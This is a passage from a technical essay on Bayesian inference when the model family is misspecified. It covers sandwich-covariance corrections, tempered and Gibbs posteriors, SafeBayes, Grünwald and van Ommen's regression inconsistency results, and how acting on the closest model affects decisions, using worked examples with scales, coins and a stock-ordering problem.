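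The theorem assumes that θ* lies in the interior of the family and that the curvature there is positive. It doesn't apply to the earlier learner who allowed only coins between 70% and 90%, because that learner's posterior concentrated at the edge of the range.

### Replacing the posterior

The wrong posterior width also leads to worse decisions, which may matter even to a Bayesian who treats the posterior as an expression of belief with no guarantee of coverage. Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, showed that replacing the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on $\hat\theta$ with the sandwich covariance, in general lowers the asymptotic frequentist risk of inference about θ*. Frequentist risk is the average loss over repeated data sets.

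Suppose the person with the scale must declare a weight for shipping, and each gram declared too low costs nine times as much as each gram too high. The best declaration is then the posterior's 90th percentile. With a true variance of 4, the ordinary posterior adds too small a margin, so the declaration is too low about 26% of the time rather than 10%, and the average cost is about 26% higher than with the sandwich posterior. Under squared-error loss, the best declaration would be $\hat\theta$ for both posteriors, so their widths would make no difference. *Risk of Predictive Distributions and Bayesian Model Comparison of Misspecified Models* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends Müller's question to predictions and model comparison.

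### Tempering the likelihood

Another repair changes the update itself. A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$\pi_\eta(\theta\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_i)^{\eta}$$

Ordinary updating uses a rate of η = 1. A rate of 1/4 gives four observations the weight of one. In large samples the posterior covariance is $V^{-1}/(\eta n)$, so this rate doubles the posterior's width. With a single parameter, the posterior covariance equals the sandwich covariance when η = V/K. In the weighing example, the right rate is therefore 1/4 if the true variance is 4, and 4 if it is 0.25.

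Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, work through this normal example, and point out that the ideal rate depends on the unknown true variance. (Here it would be simpler to add the variance to the family as a second parameter. Tempering is of more use where the analyst can't say what is wrong.) They compare four ways of choosing η from the data. One of these, due to Syring and Martin, aims directly at coverage:

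1. Draw many bootstrap data sets.
2. Compute the tempered posterior's 95% region on each resampled data set.
3. Count how often the region contains the estimate from the original data, which stands in for θ*.
4. Adjust η and repeat until the share is 95%.

In a linear regression where the size of the errors depended on one input, all four methods did well under mild misspecification, but only this method reached 95% coverage under severe misspecification. With heavy-tailed errors, the methods differed much less. Wu and Martin acknowledge that there is still no formal proof that the algorithm achieves its target coverage. It is also slow because it needs posteriors for many data sets and many rates. *Fast Calibration of Generalized Posteriors via Dirichlet Reweighting* (2026) proposes a faster version that puts random weights on the observations, but it also gives only a heuristic justification,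 not a guarantee.

All four methods failed badly in another of Wu and Martin's examples, where the goal was to estimate the change in a diagnostic measure, such as blood pressure, above which patients tend to report that a treatment worked. A logistic regression with the wrong curve put this threshold in the wrong place. Coverage got worse as the sample grew because the posterior narrowed around the wrong value. Adjusting the learning rate couldn't fix this, since it changes the posterior's width without moving its large-sample centre. A Gibbs posterior, which replaces the log-likelihood with the negative of a chosen loss, did work. Wu and Martin used the share of patients misclassified by the threshold as the loss, so the posterior targeted the threshold directly. With the learning rate set for coverage, its coverage reached 95%.

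### Why one rate can't fix several parameters

With several parameters, we need $V^{-1}/\eta = V^{-1}KV^{-1}$, which means $K = V/\eta$. A single rate therefore works only if $K$ and $V$ are proportional. Suppose the same person weighs two objects on two scales and assumes a variance of 1 for both, but the true variances are 4 for the first scale and 0.25 for the second. Then $V$ is the identity matrix, while $K$ has 4 and 0.25 on its diagonal.

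| Learning rate | Coverage of the 95% interval, first object | Coverage, second object |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 95% | over 99.99% (four times too wide) |
| 1 | 67% | 99.99% (twice too wide) |
| 4 | 38% | 95% |

No single rate is right for both. The same problem arises when parameters have correlated errors, because the posterior's ellipse can point in a different direction from the ellipse of actual errors. *Gibbs posterior inference on multivariate quantiles* (2020) gives an example in which calibration enlarges the credible ellipse until it roughly matches the confidence ellipse in its widest direction. The region as a whole then has adequate coverage but is larger than necessary in other directions.

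Correcting every direction requires a matrix. Tamano and Tomo (2025), in *Location-Scale Calibration for Generalized Posteriors*, build on a 2014 method called the open-faced sandwich. They draw samples from the posterior, then shift and rescale them so that their covariance equals an estimate of the sandwich covariance. For the two scales, this doubles each sample's distance from the centre along the first axis and halves it along the second. The learning rate then no longer matters for large datasets, because the rescaling removes its effect on the posterior's width.

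In a simulation of 200 data sets with grouped observations, a tenth of which had large extra errors, the coverage of uncorrected 95% intervals fell from 100% to 10.5% as the learning rate rose from 0.01 to 100. With a sandwich correction, coverage stayed between 96.5% and 97.0%. Coverage here means how often the intervals contained the value that the estimator converges to, about 0.816. The coefficient that generated the data was 2, but the method included a penalty that pulls estimates towards zero. The corrected intervals were about 0.19 wide, so they fell far short of 2. A sandwich correction makes the stated uncertainty accurate for the estimator's limit, and Andrews and colleagues quote White's 1982 warning that this limit "may or may not be consistent for particular parameters of interest."

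### Detecting the problem

Since K equals V when the model is correct, a difference between them is evidence that it isn't. White turned this into the information matrix test. The analyst fits the model, estimates both matrices at the fitted parameter, and rejects the model if they differ by more than chance would explain. According to *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026), the test can detect faults in logistic regression such as omitted variables, nonlinearity and a wrong link function, without the analyst having to name an alternative model. For the same reason, a rejection doesn't identify which fault is present.

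For the scale, V is 1 and the estimate of K is the average squared residual. With 100 weighings and a correct model, that average would usually fall between about 0.7 and 1.3, so an average near 4 would be decisive evidence against the model. But the test misses any misspecification that leaves V and K equal. Suppose the scale's errors are spread evenly between −1.73 and +1.73 grams. Their variance is 1, so the model passes the test, and the credible interval for the weight has about the right coverage in large samples. But the model still assigns 8% probability to errors larger than 1.73 grams in either direction, which never happen.

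For a model with k parameters, the test compares k(k+1)/2 distinct matrix entries, which is 55 for ten parameters. Golden, Henley and colleagues (2016), in *Generalized Information Matrix Tests for Detecting Model Misspecification*, report that for many years few people used the test outside linear regression because it was unstable, possibly due to the number of comparisons. They developed versions that compare summaries of the two matrices, and in their simulations those with fewer comparisons performed better. Analysts can also compare only some of the entries, but then the result depends on which ones. *Information matrix test for normality of innovations in stationary time series models* (2024) calls this a weakness and suggests that analysts may need a preliminary simulation to choose the entries.

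A posterior predictive check compares data sets rather than matrices. The analyst repeatedly draws a parameter from the posterior, simulates a data set from it, and computes a statistic, then checks whether the real data's statistic is typical of the simulated ones. For the evenly spread errors, the largest error is a good statistic. Only about 1 in 6,000 simulated sets of 100 weighings would have no error beyond 1.73 grams, so the check detects the misspecification that the information matrix test missed.

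The check's result depends on the choice of statistic, though. If the analyst had compared averages, the check would have passed whatever the errors looked like, because fitting the model already matches the average. The check also uses the same data to fit the model and to judge it, which makes the simulations look more like the data than they should and can hide moderate problems. Neither method tests the model under conditions in which nobody has collected data.

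### When the posterior shouldn't collapse at all

Suppose the person with the scale weighs the object 10,000 times, the true variance of the readings is 4, and the sandwich posterior puts the object's weight within ±0.04 grams. That interval correctly reflects the uncertainty about the weight. But the model still predicts that 95% of future readings will fall within about 1.96 grams of it, and only 67% will. The corrections above widen the posterior for θ by an amount that shrinks to zero as data accumulate, so they barely improve the predictions.

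In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) fit a straight line to noisy points from a sine curve. As the number of points rises from 15 to 50 to 250, the posterior concentrates more and more tightly around one line, although no line fits. Many scientists would say their uncertainty should remain, because more data that no line can explain gives no reason to trust any single line.

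McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, trace the collapse to what Bayes' rule optimises. One can write the ordinary posterior as the distribution Q over parameters that minimises

$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\int\log p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi),$$

where Π is the prior. The first term is the average of the individual models' log losses. As n grows the prior term fades, and the way to make an average of losses small is to put all the weight on the model with the smallest loss. Their alternative, in its simplest form, moves the logarithm outside the integral:

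$$-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\int p_\theta(x_i)\,dQ(\theta)+\frac{1}{n}\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\Pi)$$

This scores the models' joint prediction, and a mixture can predict better than any of its members. In the earlier example, the true coin lands heads 60% of the time and the family is {50%, 80%}. A mixture with weight 2/3 on the 50% coin and 1/3 on the 80% coin predicts heads with a probability of exactly 60%, which lowers the expected log loss from the 50% coin's 0.693 to the minimum of 0.673. The predictively oriented posterior converges to those weights.

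McLatchie and colleagues prove that, in large samples, their posterior predicts better than the ordinary one whenever some mixture beats the best single model, and nearly as well when the family contains the truth. They also prove that its predictions have the right coverage only if some mixture reproduces the truth exactly. Their posterior is also harder to compute, because it has no simple rule for updating on a new observation and no explicit formula even for simple models.

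The posterior also loses its spread under some kinds of misspecification. If the scale's true variance is 0.25, a normal distribution with variance 1 already gives predictions that are too wide, and mixing several of them makes the predictions wider still. The best mixture is therefore a single model, and the posterior collapses onto it even though the family is wrong. *Predictively-Oriented Kalman Filtering* (2026), which extends the approach to tracking a hidden quantity over time, claims that the posterior concentrates "if and only if the model is well-specified", but this case is a counterexample.

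In what they call a preliminary investigation, White and colleagues combined the approach with adjustable corrections to the physical equations and tested it on a model of a contaminant spreading through porous ground. This gave better predictive uncertainty and less biased parameter estimates than standard inference.

Unlike an ordinary posterior, a predictively oriented posterior gives each parameter value a probability that McLatchie and colleagues interpret as the share of the data that this value describes best. In one of their regressions, a coefficient is +2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the rest. A standard Bayesian regression would estimate a coefficient near zero, which is wrong for every observation, whereas a posterior split between values near +2 and −2 describes the data correctly. For the scale with variance 4, however, the best mixture spreads θ around the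 object's weight with a standard deviation of 1.73 grams, because that spread supplies the noise missing from the model. The mixture gives the right probabilities for the next reading, but anyone who took its spread as uncertainty about the object's weight would wrongly conclude that the weight was still very uncertain after 10,000 weighings.

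## When does Bayesian updating fail to find the closest model?

A mixture of models can predict better than any one of them, and the predictively oriented posterior is designed to use this. Ordinary Bayesian updating sometimes produces such a mixture too, though it isn't designed to. The posterior then puts its weight on models that are individually much worse than the closest one. This can last for a long time, even if the closest model began with a large share of the prior.

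Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen demonstrated this failure with ordinary linear regression in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (first posted in 2014, published in revised form in 2017). In their simplest example, a fair coin flip determines how each data point is generated. On heads, the input is uniform between −1 and 1, and the output is pure noise with mean zero and variance 1/20. On tails, the input and output are both zero.

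The learner considers polynomials of degree 0 to 50. Its only mistake is to assume that the noise has the same variance at every input. The closest model is a flat line at zero with a noise variance of 1/40, the average over the two kinds of point. This model gives the correct mean output at every input, and its noise variance equals its average squared error. It is also the simplest model, and the prior gives degree 0 about 56% of the weight.

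After 100 points, the average curve under the posterior nevertheless swings far from zero at most inputs. If the learner discards the points at (0, 0) and uses only the noisy ones, the problem disappears. So the points that lie exactly on the correct line cause the problem. Grünwald and van Ommen call them in-liers, as opposed to the outliers that people usually blame when regression goes wrong.

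Their main experiment replaces the polynomials with 50 separate inputs, of which only the first four affect the output. The candidate models use the first input, the first two, and so on. As data came in, the posterior moved to models with more and more useless inputs. In their 2014 version, the squared error was about three times the closest model's until about 100 observations. The errors were also larger than the posterior predicted. With 100 candidate inputs instead of 50, recovery took much longer. When the noise really was constant, doubling the number of useless inputs made essentially no difference.

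Ridge regression fails in the same way. It uses a single model with all 50 inputs and a prior that pulls every coefficient towards zero, so the learner never has to choose between simple and complex models. The predictions were bad at first and recovered very slowly. Grünwald and van Ommen call the estimated coefficients "ridiculous" below 300 observations in a version with the noise variance fixed in advance (*Supplementary material*).

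### How bad models make a good mixture

These results look impossible at first, because Bayesian forecasts come with a guarantee that holds even when every model is false. Suppose the closest model P* has prior weight w. The probability that the learner assigns to a whole record is an average over the models, weighted by the prior, so it is at least w times the probability that P* assigns. Taking logarithms gives

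$$-\log \bar p(x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\le\;-\log p^*(x_1,\dots,x_n)+\log\frac{1}{w}.$$

The left side is the learner's total log loss when she predicts each observation from the ones before it. With w = 1/2, this total never exceeds that of P* by more than 0.69, however many observations she sees. In a continuous family no single model has positive weight, and the bound on the excess grows with the logarithm of n instead. Andrew Barron published a general result of this kind in 1998.

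For a single linear model with noise variance σ², a low log loss also implies a low squared error:

$$\text{expected log loss}=\frac{\text{expected squared error}}{2\sigma^2}+\frac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

But the learner forecasts with a mixture of models, and this formula doesn't apply to mixtures.

A flexible curve can pass close to both the easy points and the noisy points already seen, so the residuals are small and the posterior concentrates on a low noise variance. The curves in the posterior all pass near zero at input zero, where half the data lie, but they differ elsewhere. Their mixture is therefore narrow at input zero and wide everywhere else, like the true distribution. No single model in the family can match this pattern, because each has constant noise.

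Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Suppose each curve in the posterior has a noise variance of 1/200 and passes through zero at input zero. At the noisy inputs, suppose the curves scatter around their average with a variance of 0.045, and that this average is itself wrong by a squared distance of 0.05. (Log loss can be negative for continuous outcomes because a probability density can exceed 1.)

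| Forecaster | Log loss, noisy points | Log loss, easy points | Average log loss | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closest single model | 0.07 | −0.93 | −0.43 | 0.025 |
| A typical curve in the posterior | 12.77 | −1.73 | 5.52 | 0.073 |
| The mixture of those curves | 0.42 | −1.73 | −0.65 | 0.050 |

The mixture has lower log loss than the closest model, but its squared error is twice as high, and a typical model in the mixture performs terribly. A learner who judges forecasts by log loss alone would not notice these problems.

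Grünwald and van Ommen observed this in their main experiment, where the Bayesian forecasts for one simulated record had a lower cumulative log loss than the closest model until about 100 observations. They call this *hypercompression*, because log loss measures how many bits a code based on the forecasts would need to store the data. If the family and prior were right, the forecasts would beat a model drawn from the prior by K units with probability at most $e^{-K}$. After about 90 observations, the lead over the closest model exceeded 30 units, which corresponds to a probability below one in ten trillion.

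### The condition that breaks

Hypercompression can persist only if some mixture of models is closer to the truth than every single model, which requires a non-convex family. The linear regression family is not convex, even though the average of two lines is a line. The average of two normal distributions with different means can have two humps, a shape that no member of the family has. Grünwald and van Ommen call misspecification "bad" if mixtures can get closer to the truth than the closest model, and "benign" otherwise.

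Bad misspecification doesn't by itself make the failure permanent. A family containing only a 50% coin and an 80% coin is badly misspecified when the true coin is 60%, yet the posterior still converges to the 50% coin. A lasting failure also needs a supply of bad models that never runs out, which requires a family that violates the complexity condition of the convergence theorems. The 2014 version discusses a theorem by De Blasi and Walker that guarantees convergence if, at any chosen level of precision, finitely many small neighbourhoods cover the family. This condition fails with unlimited inputs but holds with 50 or 100, so in those cases the posterior had to recover eventually, as it did.

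Grünwald and van Ommen infer that with unlimited inputs the posterior would never recover, but they concede that they haven't proved it, since no simulation can include infinitely many inputs. Grünwald and Langford (2007), in *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, proved that permanent failure is possible in a different problem, a classifier with infinitely many parameters, again with data that included in-liers. The posterior keeps most of its weight on a bad model forever, although which bad model it favours keeps changing. Their construction is much more artificial than linear regression, where Grünwald and van Ommen's experiments show that a standard method can fail for a long time before recovering.

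### Why a lower learning rate helps

Tempering the likelihood can prevent this failure if the learning rate η is low enough. In the earlier convergence argument, a rival's likelihood ratio against P*, raised to a power, had to average less than 1 under the truth. Some powers failed this condition when P* was false. Here η is that power, and the average must be at most 1 for every model in the family. For the true 60% coin and the family {50%, 80%}, this condition holds for η up to about 0.38.

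Grünwald and van Ommen show that, at or below the critical rate, tempered updating is equivalent to ordinary updating with a different family:

$$p^{(\eta)}_\theta(x)=p_0(x)\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p^*(x)}\right)^{\eta}$$

The closest model's counterpart in the new family is $p_0$, so the new family contains the truth. Applying Bayes' rule to this family gives the tempered posterior, because $p_0$ and $p^*$ don't depend on θ and cancel. For the coins at η = 0.3, the 50% coin becomes the true 60% coin. The 80% coin becomes one that lands heads 69% of the time and tails 30%, with the remaining 0.5% on an outcome that never happens. Writing down the new family requires knowing the truth, but the learner can compute the tempered posterior from the original family.

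Convergence is also easier to prove for a tempered posterior (also called a fractional posterior) when the family does contain the truth. The proof has to show that any set U of bad models loses its posterior weight. With each likelihood measured relative to the truth, the average unnormalised weight of U after n observations is

$$\int_U\left(\mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\left(\frac{p(X)}{p_0(X)}\right)^{\eta}\right]\right)^{n}d\Pi(P).$$

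At η = 1 the expectation is typically 1 for every rival, because averaging $p/p_0$ under $p_0$ adds up the probabilities in p. The average weight then doesn't shrink, so the proof for ordinary updating needs the complexity condition. For any η below 1, the expectation is below 1 for every rival that differs from the truth. If the rivals in U all differ from the truth by at least some fixed amount, the integral falls exponentially however many there are, because their prior weights add up to at most 1.

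The remaining condition is that the prior gives enough weight to the neighbourhood of the truth. Bhattacharya, Pati and Yang developed this theory in *Bayesian fractional posteriors* (2016). *Bayesian sparse multiple regression for simultaneous rank reduction and variable selection* (2016) uses it because a much broader class of priors gives provably optimal behaviour once the likelihood is tempered.

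A learning rate of 0.99 is therefore low enough for the proof when the family contains the truth. Under bad misspecification, the rate must be below the critical value, which may be far below 0.99. Tempering the posterior with a learning rate of η also slows learning by a factor of roughly 1/η, so a needlessly low rate wastes data. No learning rate helps if the prior excludes the neighbourhood of the closest model.

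### SafeBayes

The critical rate depends on the truth, so the learner has to estimate it from data. Bayesians often set other tuning constants by minimizing the total log loss of sequential forecasts, but this method fails for the rate because hypercompression makes that loss lowest near η = 1, where the posterior is at its worst. In the ridge experiment, the method did about as badly as ordinary updating.

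SafeBayes, which Grünwald introduced in 2012, uses a different score:

1. Take a grid of rates. The main experiment used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each rate and each observation, compute the tempered posterior from the earlier observations only.
3. Compute each model's own log loss on the new observation, and average these losses with the posterior's weights.
4. Add up the averages over the record, and choose the rate with the lowest total.

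In symbols, SafeBayes minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\pi_\eta(\cdot\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}\left[-\log p_\theta(x_i)\right].$$

SafeBayes takes the logarithm before averaging over models, rather than after, as the usual score does. In the table above, the usual score would give the posterior −0.65, better than the closest model's score, while SafeBayes would give it 5.52. On average, the SafeBayes score is low only if most of the posterior's weight is on individually good models. A second version scores only the model at the posterior mean of the parameters, so averaging the predictions of poor models can't improve that score either.

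In the polynomial example, SafeBayes set the learning rate to about 0.4, and the resulting curve stayed close to the correct flat line. It also set rates near 0.4 in most runs of the main experiment, where it needed about twice as many observations to reach a given squared error as it did with constant noise. This is about the best one could expect, since half of the observations are identical and carry almost no information. When the model was correct, SafeBayes did slightly worse than ordinary updating in the main experiment but better in ridge regression, because the true coefficients there were much smaller than the prior implied.

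The version that averages over models gave accurate estimates of its errors. The version that uses the posterior mean usually had lower squared error but overestimated its errors, so neither was clearly better overall.

The main convergence proof for SafeBayes assumes a fixed upper limit on the ratio of the probabilities that any two models give the same outcome. Normal regression violates this assumption because the ratio of two normal densities has no upper limit. The proof also applies to an average of the posteriors from all earlier sample sizes, not to the final posterior. Grünwald and van Ommen describe relying on the method beyond these conditions as a leap of faith, though they expect the theory to be extended to cover such uses. The learning rate that SafeBayes selects also depends on the order of the observations, even when that order is meaningless.

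Other methods choose the rate for other purposes. SafeBayes scores rates by how well they predict, not by coverage, and it was among the methods that fell short on coverage in Wu and Martin's comparison. A rule by Holmes and Walker, also in that comparison, sets the rate so that a tempered update is expected to gain as much information as an ordinary update would if the model were true. In the earlier weighing example with a true variance of 4, this rule gives a rate between 1/2 and 1 for a single weighing, depending on the prior, whereas correct coverage requires 1/4. *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian inference* (2025) infers the rate itself by Bayesian methods. No single rate is best for every purpose, so the analyst has to decide what the posterior is for before choosing one.

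### How much this matters in practice

Grünwald and van Ommen concede that ordinary updating is fine for anyone who cares only about log loss. A person compressing data, or betting repeatedly on outcomes from the same source, would be worse off with SafeBayes. But people usually run a regression to learn the curve or the coefficients, or to estimate how large their errors will be. Ordinary updating got all of these wrong, which is a serious limitation for a method valued for serving every purpose with one posterior.

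It is less clear how often real data cause the failure. Few analysts would assume constant noise after seeing a plot in which half the points sit at exactly (0, 0). But the same problems appeared on a smaller scale when Grünwald and van Ommen gave the easy points a little noise. Another standard prior worked well with 50% easy points but failed badly when the share was somewhat higher. Fixing the noise variance well above its best value also prevented the failure. AIC, BIC and several forms of cross-validation, all common methods of model selection, had severe problems with these data too.

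In 2014, Grünwald and van Ommen wrote that they did not know whether bad misspecification occurs in practice. By 2017 they cited a preliminary report by Rianne de Heide, who had found the same overfitting as in their simulations in daily maximum temperatures at Seattle airport and in air pollution measurements from London. The noise appeared to vary in both data sets, and SafeBayes did substantially better than ordinary updating. This is evidence that the failure isn't confined to simulations, but two data sets can't show how common it is. The risk is probably greatest when a very flexible family assumes constant noise and some region of the data is much less noisy than the rest.

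An analyst can check for this by plotting the variance of the posterior's forecasts against the input. In the polynomial example, the variance drops sharply at zero, which no single model in the family allows. A SafeBayes rate far below 1 is another warning sign. Grünwald and van Ommen recommend using such signs to improve the model if the goal is to understand the data rather than to make one kind of prediction. In the polynomial example, that would mean letting the noise variance depend on the input.

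## Is the closest model good enough to act on?

Someone who can't improve a model may still have to make decisions with it. The usual way is to choose the action that would be best if the fitted model were true. Whether this works depends on the decision as much as on the model.

As the previous section showed, a Bayesian's total log loss never exceeds that of a model with prior weight w by more than log(1/w), whatever the data and even if every model is wrong. With a million models and equal prior weights, the learner's total loss is at most 13.8 more than the best model's. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the result by treating the models as experts and the posterior weights as the learner's trust in them. Whenever an expert predicts better than the learner, her trust in it grows. Trust can't exceed 1, at which point her predictions match the expert's.

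Demski and Garrabrant warn that when the truth is outside the prior, a learner may not get anything beyond this kind of predictive accuracy. The posterior can oscillate forever, as it did with the two tied coins. Probabilities may be miscalibrated. For example, a learner who settles on the 50% coin will see heads 60% of the time. Estimates of hidden quantities and causal structure may also be wrong, and estimates of a mean can be arbitrarily bad.

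The closest model can get the mean badly wrong. Suppose 99% of insurance claims are spread evenly between $0 and $2,000, and the other 1% are close to $10 million. If the model family consists of Laplace distributions, which are symmetrical with a sharp peak, the closest one has its mean at the median claim, about $1,010. The average claim is about $101,000, so an insurer that charged the model's mean would lose nearly $100,000 per claim on average.

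The same gap between prediction and action appears in the theory of AIXI, an idealised agent whose prior covers every computable way of generating its observations. Demski and Garrabrant point out that AIXI's predictions have bounded loss relative to any computable predictor, but that the known optimality results for its actions all assume the prior includes the true environment.

### How much a nearby model can cost

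If the closest model is close enough to the truth, acting on it can't be very costly. Suppose the loss from any action always lies between 0 and 1. Let a* be the best action under the closest model P*, and a₀ the best action under the truth. The total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P* give to any event. Switching from one distribution to the other changes an action's expected loss by at most TV, so

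$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(a^*)]\le\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[L(a^*)]+\mathrm{TV}\le\mathbb{E}_{P^*}[L(a_0)]+\mathrm{TV}\le\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[L(a_0)]+2\,\mathrm{TV}.$$

The middle step holds because a* is the best action under P*. By Pinsker's inequality, TV is at most $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$, so acting on the closest model is worse than acting on the truth by at most $\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P^*)}$.

For the 60% coin and the 50% model, the KL divergence is 0.0201 and the bound on excess loss is 0.2007. Suppose a gambler has to bet on one side, losing 1 if she is wrong and 0 if she is right. Under the 50% model, both bets have the same expected loss, so she might bet on tails. Her true expected loss is then 0.6, compared with 0.4 for betting on heads. The excess is 0.20, almost equal to the bound.

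The bound also applies to a Bayesian who acts on her current mixture before each of n independent outcomes. If the closest model has prior weight w, her average excess loss is, in expectation, at most

$$\sqrt{2\left(\mathrm{KL}(P_0\|P^*)+\frac{\log(1/w)}{n}\right)}.$$

For the coins this is 0.204 over 1,000 flips. So the log-loss guarantee limits the damage from decisions about the next outcome if the closest model is near the truth.

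In many applications, the closest model isn't close enough. A KL divergence of 1/2 makes the bound 1, which rules nothing out. KL divergence also adds up over independent observations, so for a decision that depends on 25 flips at once, the bound is useless even for the 50% model. A learner also usually can't estimate the divergence (see the first section).

### When the closest model keeps what matters

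A badly wrong model can still lead to exactly the right decision. The clearest case involves exponential families, which have densities of the form

$$p_\theta(x)=h(x)\exp\{\theta^\top T(x)-A(\theta)\},$$

where T(x) is a list of features of the data and A(θ) makes the probabilities add up to one. The coin-flip, normal and exponential distributions all have this form. The expected log loss is $A(\theta)-\theta^\top\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[T(x)]$ plus a constant. Setting its derivative to zero gives

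$$\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[T(x)]=\nabla A(\theta^*)=\mathbb{E}_{P_{\theta^*}}[T(x)].$$

The closest model reproduces the true averages of T, as long as it isn't at the edge of the allowed range. In a normal family with both parameters free, the closest model therefore has the true mean and variance, whatever the shape of the true distribution.

If the ranking of actions depends only on these averages, the closest model ranks them correctly. Under squared-error loss, the best prediction is the mean, so any such family that matches the mean is good enough. An investor who cares only about the mean and variance of her portfolio's return can use the closest normal distribution even if real returns aren't normal, as long as the family lets the means, variances and correlations vary freely.

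Regression with normal errors of a fixed variance has a similar property, because its log loss is squared error on another scale. Even if no line is right, the closest one has the smallest squared error of any line on inputs like those in the data, though that error may still be large.

### An ordering problem

Decisions can go wrong when they depend on something other than the matched averages. Suppose a shop orders stock each morning and loses 1 for each unsold unit and 9 for each unit of unmet demand. Daily demand, in hundreds of units, is uniform between 0 and 2, but the shop's model family contains only exponential distributions, one for each mean μ.

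Ordering slightly more costs 1 when demand falls short of the order, and saves 9 when demand exceeds it. The best order is therefore the one that demand exceeds 10% of the time, which is the 90th percentile. For uniform demand this is 1.8. An order of q between 0 and 2 has an expected cost of

$$C(q)=\frac{q^2}{4}+\frac{9(2-q)^2}{4},$$

so the best order costs 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90 per day.

The expected log loss of an exponential with mean μ is log μ + 1/μ, which is smallest at μ = 1, the true mean of demand. But the 90th percentile of the exponential with μ = 1 is log 10 = 2.30, which is more than customers ever want. A shop that orders 2.30 has an average of 1.30 units left over, so its cost is 1.30 per day, 45% more than necessary.

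The exponential with mean 1.8/2.30 = 0.78 is also in the family, and it gives the right order because its 90th percentile is 1.8. Its expected log loss is 1.033, against 1.000 for the closest model. After 1,000 days, the data typically favour the closest model by a factor of about $e^{33}$, so Bayesian updating rules out the model that would have led to the best order.

The damage depends on the costs. In the next table, the cost of an unsold unit stays at 1 and the cost of unmet demand varies.

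| Cost per unit of unmet demand | Best order | Order from the closest model | Extra cost | Mean of the exponential that gives the best order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 9% | 1.44 |
| 3.9 | 1.59 | 1.59 | none | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 2.30 | 45% | 0.78 |

If the family were correct, one value of μ would be right for every row, but here each decision needs a different value. The shop has one clue that something is wrong: its model predicts that it will run out on one day in ten, and it never does. Under the model, 50 days without running out has a probability of about 0.5%.

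### Updating on the cost instead of the likelihood

The shop can also aim at the cost directly. An earlier section described the ordinary posterior as the distribution that minimises average log loss plus a penalty for moving away from the prior. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, keep this structure but allow any loss ℓ(θ, x) in place of log loss. They choose the distribution ν that minimises

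$$\int \ell(\theta,x)\,d\nu(\theta)+\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\pi).$$

The solution is the Gibbs posterior,

$$\pi(\theta\mid x)\propto\pi(\theta)\,e^{-\ell(\theta,x)},$$

because the sum above equals the KL divergence from ν to this distribution, plus a constant. If ℓ is log loss, the formula becomes Bayes' rule.

Bissiri and colleagues justify the KL penalty by requiring that updating on one half of the data and then the other give the same result as updating on all the data at once. Within the broad class of penalties they consider, only KL divergence meets this requirement.

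They also address an old objection to using Bayes' rule with a wrong family: if no θ is true, it is hard to say what a probability for θ could mean. They quote a 1981 remark that Bayesian analysis then has "no obvious meaning". They answer by defining θ as the value that minimises expected loss under the truth. Such a value can exist whether or not any model is right, so a person can have beliefs about it. Jewson adds that the resulting posterior is valid only for someone who accepts this sum as the right way to judge candidate beliefs.

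In the ordering problem, θ can be the order, and ℓ can be the total cost that this order would have incurred on past days. The posterior then concentrates at 1.8 without a model of demand. The loss could also come from a divergence other than KL, which would change the target again.

The width of a Gibbs posterior depends on the units of the loss. Suppose the costs of 1 and 9 are in dollars. In large samples, the 95% interval for the best order then covers it about 86% of the time. If the shop keeps its accounts in cents, every loss is 100 times larger, the interval is ten times narrower, and its coverage drops to about 12%. Multiplying the loss by the right learning rate corrects this. That rate is 5/9 for dollars and 1/180 for cents, but the shop would have to estimate it from data.

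Jewson explains that ordinary log loss has no such free scale because probabilities must add up to one. *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria* (2018) treats the calibration as essential, since a Bayesian should be willing to offer bets at the odds in her posterior.

### Fitting first or fitting for the decision

Elmachtoub, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation*, compare three ways of turning data into a decision:

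- Fit first: estimate the model by maximum likelihood, then choose the best action under it.
- Fit for the decision: choose the parameter whose recommended action would have cost least on the past data.
- Skip the model: choose whichever action would have cost least on the past data.

Each method is judged by its regret, which is the expected cost of its decision minus the lowest possible expected cost. If the family contains the truth, all three regrets shrink in proportion to 1/n, where n is the sample size. In large samples, fitting first then does best and skipping the model does worst. This ranking applies to the whole distribution of regret, so fitting first is no more likely than the other two methods to exceed any given level of regret. Fitting first does best because it uses maximum likelihood, which has the smallest large-sample error when the model is correct, and regret is roughly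 a quadratic function of that error.

If the family is wrong, the ranking reverses. The regret from skipping the model still goes to zero, but the regret from fitting the model first or fitting it for the decision can converge to a positive value. The limit for fitting first is at least as high as the limit for fitting for the decision.

With one product and one parameter, choosing μ for the decision amounts to choosing the order directly, so the last two methods coincide. Large-sample formulas give these average regrets for the shop after 100 days:

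| Method | Demand exponential with mean 1 | Demand uniform from 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fit first | 0.027 | 0.40 |
| Fit for the decision | 0.045 | 0.009 |

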